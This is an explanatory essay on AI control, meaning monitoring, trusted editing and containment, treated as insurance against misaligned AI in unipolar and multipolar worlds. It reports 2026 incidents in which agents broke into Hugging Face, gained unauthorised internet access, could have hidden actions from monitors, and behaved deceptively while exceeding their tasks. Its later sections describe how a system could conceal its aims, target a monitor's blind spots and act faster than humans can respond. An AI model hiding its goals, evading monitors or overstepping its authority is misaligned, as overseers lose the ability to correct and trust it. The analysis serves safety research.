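# AI control as insurance against misaligned AI, with one dominant system or many

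## What is AI control, and what are unipolar and multipolar worlds?

AI control is the practice of limiting what an AI system can do, to prevent serious harm even if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and tries to cause harm. Researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has since recommended federal work on "AI control systems". Control resembles insurance because a developer gives up some money, speed and usefulness for protection it hopes never to need. The value of that protection depends partly on whether the world is unipolar, with one AI system or developer holding decisive power, or multipolar, with several holding comparable power.

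### Misalignment, and why a system might hide it

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a situation in which a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly narrower definition, in which a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. This excludes mistakes, such as an agent overloading a power line because it had no way of knowing that the line needed maintenance, and misuse, such as a system helping a hacker because the hacker asked. The paper's example of misalignment is an AI city planner that has settled on its own ideal layout. It knows that most residents would dislike the plan, so it fabricates polls that show support and hides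 the complaints.

"Knowingly" is a loose word here, because Shah and colleagues do not require anything like human awareness. The cause of the harm only has to lie in the model or its training, rather than in some outside fact the model never received.

Such a system might hide its aims partly because of how developers train models. They reward outputs they approve of and penalise outputs they don't, but they can only judge what they notice. Shah and colleagues imagine a stock-trading system that earns a reward for profit and a penalty whenever its overseers catch it trading on inside information. Because the penalty depends on getting caught, this kind of training can produce a system that breaks the rules only where nobody is likely to look.

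The other part is strategic. If a system has a goal of its own and knows that developers would retrain it or shut it down for misbehaving, revealing the goal would keep the system from achieving it, so behaving well under observation is the better plan. This requires no malice, only a goal that extends past the end of the test. CSET adds that an attacker who tampers with the training data can plant dangerous behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Researchers have demonstrated both concealment learned in training and planted behaviour in laboratory settings.

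It is less certain how far this carries over to ordinary use. Pistillo and colleagues collect experiments in which models lied about their actions or tried to disable the mechanisms overseeing them, but caution that behaviour in a contrived test does not establish how a model will behave in deployment. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, models can now often tell when they are in a test. Good behaviour in a test is therefore also weaker evidence than it looks.

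### Alignment changes the aims, control limits the means

Alignment tries to make a system's aims match what its developers or users intend. Control restricts what the system can accomplish without trying to change its aims, which may be bad. CSET describes alignment as seeking to ensure that AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) do not attempt undesirable behaviour, and control as seeking to ensure that they do not succeed if they try. Shah and colleagues treat the two as successive lines of defence and borrow the second from computer security, treating the model as an "untrusted insider". Pistillo and colleagues similarly compare models to human spies such as Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who had legitimate access to the secrets he passed on.

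The main practical attraction of control is that developers can test it without establishing a model's motives. Showing that a system is aligned does require establishing something about its motives, and Shah and colleagues concede that the methods for reading a model's internal workings are still far from supporting such a claim. To test control, a team deliberately makes the model try to cause harm, or a harmless stand-in for it, and observes whether the safeguards stop it. The test doesn't show what the model would do if left alone, and it doesn't need to, but it does depend on the testers' attack being about as good as the one a misaligned system would mount.

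"Control" is also used more broadly. Singapore AISI starts from the engineering sense, which means keeping a running system to its desired behaviour despite disturbances. This includes much ordinary filtering and moderation. In the narrower sense, the disturbance comes from the system itself.

Three measures recur in discussions of control. A control protocol is a fixed procedure that combines them and specifies how people may use a possibly misaligned system and who checks its work.

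In monitoring, a person or another AI system (the monitor) reviews a system's work for signs of harm. People cannot read everything that thousands of agents produce, so an automated monitor that is cheap to run can screen all of it and pass questionable cases to a more capable monitor or a person. The monitor is often a trusted model, one that its developers judge unlikely to work against them, usually because it is older and less capable.

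In trusted editing, a trusted model or a person corrects suspicious work before anyone uses it. The organisation keeps most of what the stronger system produced and replaces the part that looks wrong. CSET describes a similar method, "trusted implementation", in which the trusted model suggests another way to do the same task.

Containment limits which computers and networks an AI system can reach and what it is permitted to do. For example, an agent might be allowed to propose changes to a company's software but not to apply them without human review. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, describes a sandbox as an isolated environment that limits the damage from compromised behaviour.

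Banks have long handled their staff this way. A large payment needs two signatures, a senior colleague corrects any form that looks wrong before the money leaves, and the clerk who prepares payments has no key to the vault, so the bank doesn't have to decide whether the clerk is honest. An important difference is that the second signatory at a bank understands the payment about as well as the first, whereas a trusted model is usually weaker than the model it checks, and developers trust it partly because it is weaker. The capability gap is how far a system's abilities exceed those of its monitors.

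### Singletons and the polarity problem

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) if nobody could threaten it.

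A singleton does not have to be a single agent either. Bostrom, a philosopher, allowed for singletons that contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and even for one that forms without a ruler because every advanced culture comes to hold the same values. By that definition, thousands of AI systems with one shared aim could amount to a singleton, although someone counting machines would call the situation multipolar. Bostrom also warned that if a singleton goes wrong, there are no other states to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, as there are when one state among many goes wrong.

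In the usual account, an AI becomes a singleton by gaining what Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines this more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by an opponent. In that paper's multipolar scenario, AI systems stall before any of them gains this advantage, perhaps because of a treaty. A multipolar world can still become unipolar later if a singleton emerges.

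How likely is each? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper, call this the polarity problem: given that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence exists, what is the probability that a single superintelligence ends up shaping the future (a unipolar outcome) rather than several that cooperate or fight (a multipolar one)? They reduce the question to a race. The first system needs an attack time, AT, to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers its rivals. The second begins its rise later by a lag, LT, and then needs a defence time, DT, to protect itself. Both take equally long to become capable of acting, so that period cancels out, and the outcome is unipolar when

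AT < LT + DT.

If the leader's head start, or lag, averages 60 units of time, with an attack time of 6, a defence time of 3 and a modest spread around each, a unipolar outcome is nearly certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, its probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. In the simple model, the outcome depends on the lag relative to the attack time, and not on how fast AI systems rise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, provisionally, that defence will probably take longer than attack and that the lag will probably exceed the attack time. Either is enough for a unipolar outcome.

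They would prefer a multipolar world. If each new system has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, they write, a unipolar world gives humanity only one such chance. In a large multipolar population, about a tenth of the superintelligences will be advocates for humanity, and people may survive as junior members of a coalition. They grant that humans could also die as bystanders in a war among machines. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a further reason to doubt that a multipolar world is safer, because what matters is whether nearly all humans end up permanently disempowered, and many competing systems can cause that as surely as one can.

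The race model's inventors acknowledge that it leaves out the possibility that people detect and disable dangerous systems. Control is an attempt to do roughly that. It would also mostly act earlier, because a system in the model can attack only after it starts pursuing its goals autonomously, and developers are still preventing a controlled system from doing so.

### Developers, models and copies

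The ten per cent argument works only if each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If different teams built twenty systems independently, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. If the twenty are copies of one model, and copies share whatever aims their training left them, the chance that none is aligned is 90 per cent, the same as for a single system, however many copies there are. Real cases will fall somewhere between, since rival developers use similar methods and copies in different jobs can develop different aims. The phrase "several AI systems" is therefore too vague to support the argument, because it doesn't specify how independent the systems are.

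The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" conflate three counts: the number of developers, the number of distinct models, and the number of running copies. Developers are the organisations that build and operate powerful AI. A model is a trained network with its own set of parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each running copy of a model uses the same parameters but works on its own task with its own instructions.

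CSET describes an AI company that runs thousands of agents nonstop to write code and conduct experiments. If no other company comes close to matching it, and all the agents run on one model, the world is unipolar by developer and by model. Inside the company, however, the situation is multipolar, because thousands of agents divide up work, pass messages and could help one another against the people in charge. That possibility became hard to dismiss in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safeguard designed for one agent at a time may not fit a group of agents that can work together.

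The risks also depend on whom the agents serve. For teams of agents that work for a single user or goal, Singapore AISI's concerns are unsafe delegation and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. For agents that represent users with different interests, its concerns include conflict and collusion (cooperation between AI systems against the interests of those who oversee them).

One model can also have many operators. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter it, and what starts as one model can have thousands of independent operators. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) counts humans and AI systems separately for this reason, with labels that run from "single/single" (one human stakeholder, one AI system) to "multi/multi". It also gives reasons to expect the single/single case not to last. The creators of a powerful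 system can profit by selling copies of it, and other institutions have reason to replicate what it can do.

### Four situations for control

Sorting by these counts gives four situations, each of which strains control at a different place.

| Situation | Developers | Models | Running copies | Where control comes under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | One that matters | One | One, or a few acting as one | The monitors are far less capable than the system |
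| Many copies of one model | One | One | Thousands | A monitor may be a copy of what it monitors |
| Rival models | One or several | Several | Any number | Different models may collude, or share a weakness |
| Rival developers, only some using control | Several | Several | Any number | Some dangerous systems have no safeguards at all |

These situations overlap in practice. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of its newest model and assign an older model to watch them, while competing with laboratories whose precautions it cannot inspect. The first three situations raise the question of whether control works where a developer applies it, while the last raises a question of coverage, the share of the world's dangerous AI systems to which anyone applies control. Singapore AISI reports that nearly all leading systems are monitored in some way, though with varying rigour. But a non-adopter,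 a developer or user who runs powerful AI without control, can undo much of what careful developers achieve. Shah and colleagues, whose plan covers only Google DeepMind, acknowledge that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may accomplish little.

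## In what sense is control insurance, and what does it cost and leave out?

AI control is like insurance in that a developer bears the premium, meaning the money, speed and usefulness it gives up, before it can tell which systems would do harm. The premium therefore applies to every system that control covers, including those that would never have done any harm. In its purpose, control is closer to a door lock than to an insurance policy, because it is meant to make a catastrophe less likely and compensates nobody afterward.

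### Market insurance, self-insurance and self-protection

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker named these differences in 1972. With market insurance, a householder pays a premium and an insurer pays out if the house burns down. Self-insurance reduces the size of a possible loss, for instance with a sprinkler, and self-protection reduces its probability, for instance with a lock. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, later treated self-insurance and self-protection as alternatives to buying a policy, and Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied them to countries seeking security. The national case is closer to AI, since no country can buy a policy that would undo an invasion.

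Control is mostly self-protection. A monitor that catches an agent stealing data lowers the chance that the theft succeeds. Containment is partly self-protection and partly self-insurance, because cutting a system off from the internet makes an attack less likely to succeed and limits the damage if it does. Alignment is also self-protection, but it acts earlier, by making attempts rarer.

Market insurance could still cover smaller harms, such as the cost of rebuilding a company's servers after AI agents break into them, but it couldn't compensate humanity for losing power over its own future.

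If a developer can buy insurance, the policy affects how much it spends on safeguards. When an insurer charges only the expected cost of a loss with probability p, each dollar of payout (net of the premium) costs p/(1 − p) dollars. Safeguards that cut the probability from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would therefore cut the price from about 5.3 cents to 1 cent, as long as the insurer can see them. If it can't, the developer pays the same price with or without safeguards and has less reason to adopt them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, wrote that self-protection "would then usually be discouraged by market insurance".

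### What the protection is worth

Suppose that a model has probability p of attempting serious harm over some period, that an attempt succeeds with probability q if nobody applies control, and that a success costs L. Then

expected loss = p × q × L.

With p at 10 per cent, q at 50 per cent and L at 100 units, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units. Now add control of strength s, meaning the share of otherwise successful attempts that it stops:

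expected loss with control = p × q × (1 − s) × L.

If s is 80 per cent, control cuts the expected loss from 5 units to 1, so it is worth any premium below 4. Someone who is risk-averse, as most buyers of insurance are, would accept a higher premium.

These figures are invented, and real developers don't know any of the true values well. A safeguard's strength is especially hard to know, because developers can't easily tell an unbeatable safeguard from one that nobody has beaten yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, for example, that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

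Suppose control is equally likely to stop 80 per cent or only 10 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Its average strength is 45 per cent, and the expected saving falls to 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 units, so a developer that would have paid 3 units for control should now refuse.

The developer should also be willing to pay to learn how strong its control is. At a premium of 3, a test that revealed this would be worth up to 0.5 units. Half the time, the developer would learn that its control was strong, pay 3 and save 4. The other half, it would learn that its control was weak, keep its money and look for something better. This is a good reason for developers to spend money testing their own safeguards by attacking them.

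Using averages overstates the expected saving if control is weaker against more dangerous models. It probably is, since control tends to weaken as a system becomes more capable than its monitors. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, a modest model has a 5 per cent chance of attempting harm, and control stops 80 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, which saves 2 units. In the second, a very capable model has a 15 per cent chance of attempting harm, and control stops only 10 per cent, which saves 0.75 units. The expected saving is about 1.4 units, compared with the 2.25 we would get by using the average chance of an attempt (10 per cent) and the average strength of control (45 per cent).

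Unlike a householder who buys a lock, an AI developer that pays for control doesn't keep most of the benefit, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the developer counts a tenth of the loss as its own, control that saves the world 4 units saves the developer only 0.4. The developer will then turn down a premium of 1, even though everybody else would want it to pay.

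### How developers choose what to buy

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* is about how much usefulness developers will give up for safety. In this model, a developer is willing or able to give up only a limited amount, its "safety budget", and uses it on the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. People who want more safety can then invent safeguards that reduce risk more or sacrifice less usefulness, or they can try to enlarge the budget.

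The order of spending matters, as an invented example shows. Monitoring costs 0.5 units and saves 2, isolating the system from networks costs 1 and saves 1.5, and having people review every output costs 2 and saves 0.5. The whole package costs 3.5 and saves 4, so the premium is less than the savings. But monitoring and isolation alone cost 1.5 and save 3.5, for a net gain of 2 units instead of 0.5. Human review costs more than it saves, which is easy to miss if one asks only whether control as a whole is worth having.

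Redwood Research thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. One is a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the beliefs and values of people worried about safety but can't slow down, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. The other cares less about the risk, but its staff can extract concessions up to some limit on the burden to the developer, for instance by threatening to quit. If the staff choose the concessions, they will choose the ones that add the most safety for that burden.

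The model stops working when pressure on a developer comes from people with other priorities, such as regulators or the public. The developer will then adopt whatever safeguards satisfy them, which may have little to do with the risk. A law, for example, has to specify safeguards in advance and favour those that outsiders can verify. Redwood Research suspects that such cases may matter more than the ones its model describes well. It also argues that control does comparatively well in them, because outsiders can evaluate control more robustly than alignment. Redwood originated AI control, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reason is sound because tests of control don't depend on knowing an AI's motives.

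In principle, a legal cap on the yearly probability of an AI takeover would make developers' choices efficient again, since each would look for the cheapest way to stay under it. Redwood Research doubts this will happen. It expects companies to impose a takeover risk of something like 10 or 20 per cent a year, and thinks a government that believed such a number would take drastic action rather than negotiate over the threshold.

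"Usefulness" also has more than one meaning here. It can mean the speed of a developer's progress, so a safeguard might have the same effect as slowing all its computing power and staff by 20 per cent. It can mean the value of the model's work if the model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), or the probability that other people do not cause a catastrophe. On that last definition, the premium is partly a risk, because a careful developer that slows down may leave a careless one in front.

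### What the premium was in 2026

OpenAI's disclosures from the summer and autumn of 2026 contain some of the few public figures on the overhead of control. The clearest comes from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute that the company monitors. (Inference is the running of a model.) OpenAI requires monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) when these involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it requires monitoring for all inference with tools.

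The 20 per cent overhead applies to the inference OpenAI monitors, not to its whole computing bill. The company won't pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored inference made up a tenth of the total, the overhead would be 2 per cent of the total, and if it made up half, 10 per cent.

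If monitoring costs 20 per cent as much as the inference it covers, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on monitored inference would pay $200 million a year for monitoring. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of a successful attack without control, and safeguards with an average strength of 45 per cent, monitoring pays for itself if an attack would do at least $8.9 billion of damage. If the chance of a successful attack is only 0.1 per cent, the threshold rises to about $440 billion, which a worldwide catastrophe would still exceed. The premium therefore looks reasonable even on fairly low estimates of the danger, provided that the calculation includes the damage to everyone and the safeguards are about as strong as assumed.

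The cost of the pauses in training is harder to estimate. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Outside experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That sum is part of the damage from the incident rather than part of the insurance premium.

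OpenAI also used the pause for several kinds of safety work. It isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, both of which are control measures. It also required stronger evidence that its models were aligned before letting the largest run proceed. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment and security as three separate safeguards, but has not said how much of the delay each caused.

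Counting idle weeks would overstate the cost anyway, because researchers find other things to do. On 7 August OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted the model to higher-security environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning workloads the company analysed, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Those numbers imply that Astra-class work had taken about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI mostly lost the difference in value between the Astra experiments its researchers wanted to run and the ones they ran instead, and it did not estimate that difference.

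The September pause comes closer to being time lost to control alone. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also learned during the pause how strong its containment was. The agents reached the live internet, though OpenAI says it found no route that they could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

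The revenue OpenAI lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is mostly a cost of alignment rather than control. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed the tasks it had authority to perform. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The lost revenue could well exceed every other cost here, but OpenAI published no figure. Control is meant to make a model usable despite doubts of this kind, but OpenAI evidently did not think its safeguards were enough for a public release.

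Control can also disrupt users' work. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks. Only part of this disruption comes from control, because some of the checks are for misuse by customers and others are for unauthorised actions by the model.

### Losses that control does not cover

The expected-loss formula includes only harm that a model attempts against its developer's wishes. Other dangers are like the exclusions in an insurance policy, and they can be larger than the risk covered. If other routes to catastrophe carried an expected loss of 6 units, perfect control would lower the total from 11 to 6, and better monitoring could not reduce it further.

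#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the future without any AI system scheming against them. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems become cheaper and better substitutes, that need weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that depends on its citizens for revenue may fall behind one that taxes automated industry. These changes also reinforce one another, since wealth that no longer depends on human labour can buy political influence over the rules for further automation.

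Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, told a related story in 2021 about a "production web" of automated companies. Each company automates its management because its competitors are doing the same. The companies trade increasingly with one another, too fast for any regulator to follow, and eventually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch argued that replacing any single company or AI system would hardly change the result, because competition would push its replacement to act the same way.

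Control measures would catch almost nothing in these scenarios, because each system does the job its owner gave it. Even a monitor that reviewed every action would find no attempt at sabotage. Requiring a person to approve large decisions might slow things down, but that requirement is a burden companies accept in exchange for protection, and competition gives every company a reason to drop it.

People might not be able to prevent this even if they foresaw it, had obedient AI systems to help them, and still owned the companies. An owner who slows down alone falls behind those who don't, and ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it, which might have little need of its citizens by then. The outcome depends largely on whether governments could agree on limits in time.

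#### Honest but mistaken safety research

Developers hope to use AI systems to make later systems safe. OpenAI, for instance, is pursuing automated research partly because it "could help us solve alignment". A scheming system might sabotage this work, and control is supposed to catch that. But a system with no hidden aims could also make a later system unsafe by accident. It might propose, in good faith, a training method for aligning the next model that is supported by a persuasive argument and successful experiments on small models but fails on the large one.

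A monitor looking for sabotage would find none. Trusted editing would help only if the editor could spot the mistake, and an editor weaker than the system that made it may not. OpenAI's measurements illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish when it estimated how often its agents succeed at research tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. A claim that some method will align a future model has no outcome to check until that model exists.

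If the mistaken research produces a misaligned successor, control still offers some protection, because the developer can apply it to the successor and the original formula applies again. That helps only if the developer keeps its safeguards in place even when it believes the new model is aligned, and if those safeguards are still strong enough for a more capable system.

#### Seizing power with obedient AI

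Control protects a developer from its model, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model to harm others. People who seize power have always depended on soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order, and AI systems that obey whoever commands them would remove that obstacle.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes how this could happen with a company. The leading AI developers are now only a few months apart, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, that lead could become an enormous gap in ability. The leader's systems might then outclass human institutions and every rival system, and police and armed forces would come to depend on that company. If its AI were loyal to the chief executive instead of the lawful chain of command, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and develop weapons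 that threatened the state. All this depends on how suddenly capabilities rise, which is uncertain.

Every control protocol in such a company could work as designed. Some would even help the plotters, because a safeguard that stops a model from contacting outsiders without permission also stops it from reporting a crime. Records of what the systems did could expose a plot, but only if someone independent of the plotters can read them. Planned Obsolescence therefore favours remedies in which a third party verifies what AI companies are doing.

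### How rivalry changes the exclusions

Gradual disempowerment is a bigger concern in a multipolar world, because competition drives it. A single dominant developer or government could choose to keep people in important roles and accept the lost efficiency, since nobody could overtake it. With many rivals, even those that want to keep people in charge may be unable to do so without falling behind.

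The danger that a leading company will seize power is greatest when no one else has comparable systems, because rivals that did could resist it. But with several powerful developers, more groups might try, and a company that only matches its foreign competitors could still overpower its own government.

The effect of rivalry on mistaken research is less clear. Separate teams can find one another's errors, which a lone developer can't count on. But they may share methods and blind spots, and a team in a race has less time to check a result before building on it.

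Keeping several companies level would therefore make it harder for one of them to seize power, but it would also put more competitive pressure on all of them. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that a tighter race leaves less slack for alignment and control. The August pause was a small example of that pressure. The Next Web reported that while OpenAI held back its largest run, Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough to continue.

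## Can control hold when one system far outstrips its monitors?

Control probably cannot hold forever against a system whose capabilities keep growing faster than those of its monitors, and most of its advocates claim only that it can hold long enough to be useful. How long it holds depends on how fast the capability gap widens, and progress in 2026 seems to have been faster than at least one leading control researcher expected.

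### The case against relying on control

Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of a system that far outstrips its monitors in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided safety methods into "capability control", which limits what a system can do, and "motivation selection", which shapes its goals. These correspond roughly to control and alignment.

Bostrom saw weaknesses in every kind of capability control. A system cut off from the outside world is useful only if people read its answers, and it may persuade them to let it out. A system kept ignorant or slow enough to be safe may be too weak to help, while a more capable one may infer the information its developers withheld. Tripwires, which shut a system down when a test finds something suspicious, work only for dangers that somebody thought to test for. Bostrom concluded that limiting capabilities could at best be a temporary supplement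 to alignment. Developers who relied on it alone would have to keep a superintelligence confined permanently.

Bostrom warned that good behaviour from a weak system proves little. A misaligned system that understands its situation would cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough to win, which he called a "treacherous turn". A long record of safe operation could therefore lead developers to relax their safeguards just before they need them most.

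Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that a superintelligence would find ways around control that its overseers cannot foresee. They don't think being unable to name those ways weakens their argument, since someone playing a top chess engine can predict that it will win without predicting its moves. Outside chess the defender is worse off, because people don't know all the rules. An Aztec who saw Spanish ships arrive in 1519 might have guessed that the strangers were dangerous, but could not have predicted guns. A superintelligence might likewise exploit facts about computers, physics or human psychology that nobody has discovered yet.

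Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that practice would help much. Developers can practice only on systems too weak to defeat them, and the first system strong enough to win may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter. If the safeguards fail then, developers won't be able to fix them and try again.

Whether control can hold depends largely on how far the system outstrips its monitors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. If the gap is that large, those who doubt that control can hold are very likely right, since no group of fieldmice could supervise a person.

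The chess comparison proves less than it seems to for smaller gaps, because chess players start with equal pieces, while the overseers of an AI system start with nearly all the advantages. They own the computers, decide what the system may access, can run it through the same situation a thousand times, and can switch it off. Even a club player can beat a far stronger chess engine if the engine starts with too few pieces. But this kind of advantage is limited, and a strong enough opponent overcomes it. The Aztecs were on home ground and far outnumbered the Spanish, who still won with the help of local allies and smallpox.

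Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, rejects the pessimists' view. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. In his view, developers have trained models so hard on narrow measures of success that the models cheat to score well. This explanation fits the incidents of 2026 well, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. But we can infer little from it about a system far more capable than its monitors, which nobody has yet observed.

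### Control as protection for a limited period

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who did much to develop AI control, largely accept Bostrom's conclusion. Since early 2024 they have argued for using control mainly on the first systems powerful enough to transform research, and they do not expect it to work against wildly superhuman ones. Developers would use the controlled systems for safety research, including work on how to align or monitor the next generation. Ideally, developers would replace control with something better by the time it became too weak.

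Suppose human researchers working alone would need four years to make alignment reliable, and controlled AI systems triple their pace. Two years of effective control would then yield six years' worth of work, which is more than enough. If faster AI progress cuts the period of effective control to one year, it yields only three years' worth, and the developers fall short unless safety research has sped up as well.

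Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to solve alignment, and that one able to solve it would be too dangerous to trust with the job. This would be persuasive if ability were a single quantity, but a system can be excellent at writing code and running experiments while remaining poor at deceiving people over long periods, and much safety research consists of code and experiments. The objection is stronger for the rest of the work, which is judging whether a method will still work on a more capable system, because people may be unable to check the answer.

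Monitors can also improve during this period. The most capable model today may later serve as a trusted monitor, and a developer can train better monitors using what it learns from failed attempts. Protection lasts longer if monitors keep pace. Otherwise, the developer has only postponed the problem, and some critics argue that the delay would make the eventual failure worse.

### An illustrative model of the gap

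A simple model shows how control might weaken. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. Chess players use ratings to convert a difference in strength into an expected score, and the same curve can stand in for a contest between a system and its monitor. Let g be the capability gap in rating points, positive when the system is stronger. The chance that the monitor catches any one harmful act is then

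1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)).

A monitor catches 91 per cent of harmful acts by a system 400 points weaker than itself, and half of those by an equal system. It catches 9 per cent when the system is 400 points stronger, and about 1 per cent when the system is 800 points stronger.

Taking power would probably require many separate acts, so a monitor with a 9 per cent catch rate would have many chances to detect one. If ten acts were needed, the chance of missing all of them would be (10/11)^10, or 39 per cent, leaving a 61 per cent chance of at least one detection. At +800, the chance of at least one detection falls to about 9 per cent, and the system would have to carry out about 70 acts before that chance reached 50 per cent.

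The number of steps a system must take therefore matters nearly as much as the capability gap between it and its monitors. A plan that depended on building factories or recruiting people would give monitors far more chances to catch it than one the system could finish on a few computers. Pessimists would reply that a superintelligence would look for a plan with few steps.

#### When the acts are not independent

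The figure of 61 per cent is based on the monitor having an independent chance of catching each act. If all ten acts exploit the same blind spot, the monitor has only one chance. Suppose it has a 9 per cent chance of being able to recognise the method, and that if it can, it catches every use. The chance of detection is then 9 per cent, whether the system acts once or ten times. If we think independent chances and a shared blind spot are equally likely, the overall chance of detection across ten acts is about 35 per cent.

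Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest here. If nobody has imagined a route, a monitor would probably miss it every time, and adding more monitors doesn't help if they share the blind spot.

A misaligned system would also choose its acts rather than draw them at random. Suppose the monitor catches 9 per cent of harmful acts on average but only 1 per cent of acts of one particular kind. A system that knew this could stick to that kind and lower the chance of detection over ten acts from 61 per cent to about 10 per cent. But it would first have to find out what the monitor misses, and a single failed experiment could expose it. Developers therefore benefit from not telling the system how they monitor it.

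#### When the response comes too late

Detecting the tenth act doesn't help if that act completes the takeover. If the system can carry out two more acts before people understand an alarm and respond, only a detection among the first seven acts comes early enough, and the chance of stopping the plan falls from 61 to 49 per cent. If it can carry out eight more, only a detection of the first act comes early enough, and the chance is back to 9 per cent.

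AI systems work quickly, so one could easily carry out a harmful plan before anyone responds to an alarm. If the plan takes an hour and human reviewers check alarms the next morning, even perfect detection would come too late to stop it. Developers can have alarms halt the system automatically, but then false alarms interrupt harmless work. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm for one in a thousand harmless acts, and the system performs a million harmless acts for every ten harmful ones. If the monitor catches 9 per cent of harmful acts, it would raise more than a thousand false alarms for each genuine one. Either the system would keep stopping unnecessarily, or someone would have to decide quickly which alarms to believe.

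#### What containment adds

In this model, containment is a handicap, like taking pieces from the stronger player. If restricting a system's computers and permissions reduces its effective lead by 400 points, a contained system with an 800-point lead is as easy to catch as an uncontained one with a 400-point lead. Because the handicap is fixed, how long it offsets further growth in the gap depends on the rate of progress. A 400-point handicap offsets two years of growth at 200 points a year, or one year at 400.

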